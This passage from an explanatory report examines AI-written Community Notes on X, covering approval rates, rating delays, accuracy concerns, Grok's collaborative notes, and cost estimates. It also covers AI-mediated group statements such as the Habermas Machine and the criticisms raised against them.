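| De and colleagues, all notes | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker, same set of posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |

Much of the AI lead in the first two rows may come from the choice of posts, although R Street concludes from its figures that AI notes are better. AI writers get posts that many users have already flagged, while people can write about anything. The human success rate was twice as high on the posts that Li and Bakker's writer covered as overall.

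The comparison in the third row is biased against the AI writer because, when a post had both kinds of note, the human note came first 66 per cent of the time, and human notes collected a median of 51 ratings, against 22 for AI notes. To correct for this, Li and Bakker looked at individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, centrist raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, left-leaning raters did nearly the same, and right-leaning raters scored the two about equally. When one person rated both kinds of note on the same post, 71 per cent of the comparisons were ties, the AI note won 16 per cent, and the human note won 13 per cent. AI notes seem to be at least as acceptable as human ones, but the difference is small.

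Raters were more likely to credit AI notes with good sources and neutral language, but also more likely to call them unnecessary. R Street found an AI note that correctly identified where a cartoon meme came from, but the post was a joke and made no claim about the meme's origin. R Street estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours in seven months on ratings that marked AI notes as not needed.

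AI notes are not yet fast enough to appear before most false posts spread. In June 2026, posts entered the widest feed at a median age of about three hours. In R Street's data, raters took a median of 6.0 hours to reach a verdict on an AI note and 6.3 hours on a human one. A post with both typical delays would get its note about nine hours after it appeared. The Community Writer was first on 60 per cent of the posts for which both it and another writer proposed a note, but writing notes faster can't shorten the wait for human ratings much.

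Most notes never get a verdict. In R Street's data, 71.5 per cent of AI notes and 79.5 per cent of human notes still needed more ratings or support from raters on the other side.

### Accuracy and the risk of one dominant writer

None of these approval rates measures accuracy. The closest measure in Li and Bakker's data is how often raters tagged a note as incorrect, which is still a matter of opinion. On posts with both AI and human notes, and among ratings that didn't find the note fully helpful, raters used the tag in 24.0 per cent of ratings for AI notes and 22.6 per cent for human notes, a difference that could be chance. Measuring accuracy would require checking a random sample of all AI notes, including those that raters rejected, against the evidence.

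Rejected notes can also do harm. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note that wrongly dated a television clip of crowds at an October 2025 "No Kings" protest in Boston to 2017. An AI writer with the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote it. Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it and later deleted the post. Mantzarlis's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (2025) reports that the same AI writer had published 1,143 notes since 1 September, more than any other contributor.

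Raters did block other errors. For example, one AI note about a September 2025 incident stated that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, apparently because the model lacked information about his second term.

X now runs the platform, the rating algorithm and the program that writes half of the visible notes. A blind spot in that program could affect far more notes than one volunteer's mistake, and raters can't vote for a note that nobody writes. People still cover posts that the programs miss. Of the posts with an approved note in June 2026, 30 per cent had no AI proposal, while 42 per cent had no human proposal.

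Miller and colleagues think people didn't write notes on the second group of posts because they were satisfied with the AI note. They may also have never seen the posts, or have stopped writing notes because a program usually writes one first. Indicator reports that the number of people who wrote notes each month fell by 8.4 per cent as the programme shrank in 2025. The number of human notes stayed fairly steady through March 2026, according to R Street, but the AI share of visible notes rose most sharply after that.

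### Notes that people help to revise

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and revises in response to contributors' suggestions. De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions of these notes, on 10,600 posts. Grok used 38 per cent of the suggestions that criticised a source but only 1 per cent of those that expressed a moral judgement. Later versions scored higher than first drafts on average, and notes that went through more revisions improved more.

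Even so, only 1.8 per cent of collaborative notes reached "helpful" status, well below the rates for notes written by AI or people alone. If that figure counts every version, and each successful version was on a different post, about 3 per cent of the posts got an approved note. A shortage of raters seems to be the main reason for the low rate. Half of collaborative notes had five raters or fewer, while the median was 12 for ordinary AI notes and 23 for human ones. Each new version also has to collect its own ratings, and only 41 per cent of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying some earlier ratings forward.

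The low rate may partly reflect harder posts, since about three-quarters of these posts had no other note. The raters were also more polarised than those who rate ordinary notes, which makes agreement harder to reach. Suggestions from people with extreme viewpoints were associated with smaller improvements.

### Notes across the web

For the rest of the web, Forethought proposes that browsers show a small card beside a doubtful claim, with a short correction and a link to a longer report, but only if a large majority of readers would find it helpful. Forethought's very rough guess is that a model needs about 1,000 tokens to decide whether a post needs a note and to write one, and that 100 is probably too few and 10,000 too many. At 1,000 tokens, using a good model would cost roughly 1 to 10 US cents a post.

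In X's widest feed, the Community Writer examined about 123 posts for each one that ended up with an approved note. At 1 to 10 cents a post, each visible note would cost between $1.23 and $12.30. The real cost is probably higher, because the program samples several drafts and runs several checks on them. But even a much higher cost would be small per reader once thousands of people have read the note.

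Human approval takes much more effort. R Street calculates that AI notes used 304 ratings for each note shown, including ratings of notes that were not shown. At its assumed 1.5 minutes a rating, that is 7.6 hours of volunteers' time. A recipe site or a local newspaper has no such pool of volunteers and no past ratings from which to infer raters' viewpoints.

Forethought proposes that a program predict which notes readers will find helpful, so that notes can go live before anyone has rated them. Readers' reactions would then be used to check the predictions. This would save hours when a false claim is spreading, but people would no longer approve notes before the public sees them. In R Street's data, raters rejected 11 per cent of the AI notes on which they reached a verdict. Readers would have seen those rejected notes if all the notes had gone live at once. A better predictor would lower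 that percentage, but the "No Kings" note shows how far a single false correction can spread.

The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* aimed to get more tools of this kind built. It ran for 12 weeks from July to October 2025 and offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000. Fellows were to write roadmaps, build prototypes of tools for reasoning and coordination, and present them to possible funders. The foundation hoped that some projects would become new organisations. The announcement sets no test of whether a prototype improves anyone's reasoning, so a finished prototype or a new organisation would not be evidence that it does.

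### Statements written for a group

A context note corrects a claim that someone else has made. A model can also help people who disagree find a statement that they all accept. The founding experiment is the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. They built it on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022 that is far weaker than current ones. It works like this:

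1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political or social question.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes several candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how strongly each member would endorse each candidate, and the system uses these predictions to rank them.
4. The members criticise the leading statement, and the first model uses their criticisms to write revised versions, which the system ranks again.

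The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts their preference for the model's statements over those of human mediators at a little over 56 per cent, a modest lead given that 50 per cent would mean no preference. Participants also rated the model's statements as clearer and less biased. After the discussion, group members often moved towards a shared position. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members were representative of the British population.

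The system gave dissenting opinions some weight and did not simply repeat the majority's view. But searching for a statement that people will endorse can also favour vague ones. Suppose five people discuss whether to charge drivers for entering a city centre, and three are in favour and two against. In this invented example, the second model predicts each person's endorsement on a scale from 1 to 7, and the system simply averages the predictions.

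| Statement | Each supporter | Each opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city should charge all cars | 7 | 1 | 4.6 |
| The city should charge cars, exempt disabled drivers and spend the money on buses | 6 | 4 | 5.2 |
| The centre should be pleasant and easy to reach | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

The third statement wins, but it leaves open whether to have a charge. Members could object to this when they criticise the draft, and a good revision might then resemble the second statement. But they may not object if they are pleased to have agreed on something.

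Tessler and colleagues' later paper, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), discusses a more useful kind of statement for such cases, one that records where the group agrees and where it disagrees. Members could then vote or negotiate on the disagreement. In the example, the statement might say that everyone wants better buses but two people oppose paying for them with a charge. An older tool, Pol.is, also shows where people disagree, by grouping participants according to how they vote on short statements. It doesn't try to write one statement for everybody.

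Some critics object to the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with what Habermas meant by deliberation, since on Volpe's reading he did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that somebody has to choose what the system maximises and how it combines people's preferences, and that these choices are political. Averaging the predictions, for instance, treats a small gain for three people as worth a larger loss for one.

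The system doesn't supply facts either. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes it as a tool for people who are already informed. If all five members wrongly believe that traffic in the centre has doubled, the model may include that belief in a statement they all endorse. Convergence is therefore weak evidence of better judgement. To test judgement, researchers could ask groups to forecast outcomes, such as how much traffic a charge would remove, and compare the forecasts with what happened. The original experiment measured preferences, ratings and changes of opinion, which don't show whether a group chose a good policy.

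Taking part is also slow. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that a model can combine thousands of opinions, but people must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. Far more people would be represented, but the people Tessler and colleagues saw change their minds had taken part themselves. If five representatives agree on a charge for drivers, the two opponents may first learn of the compromise when they are billed, without having heard the reasons for it.
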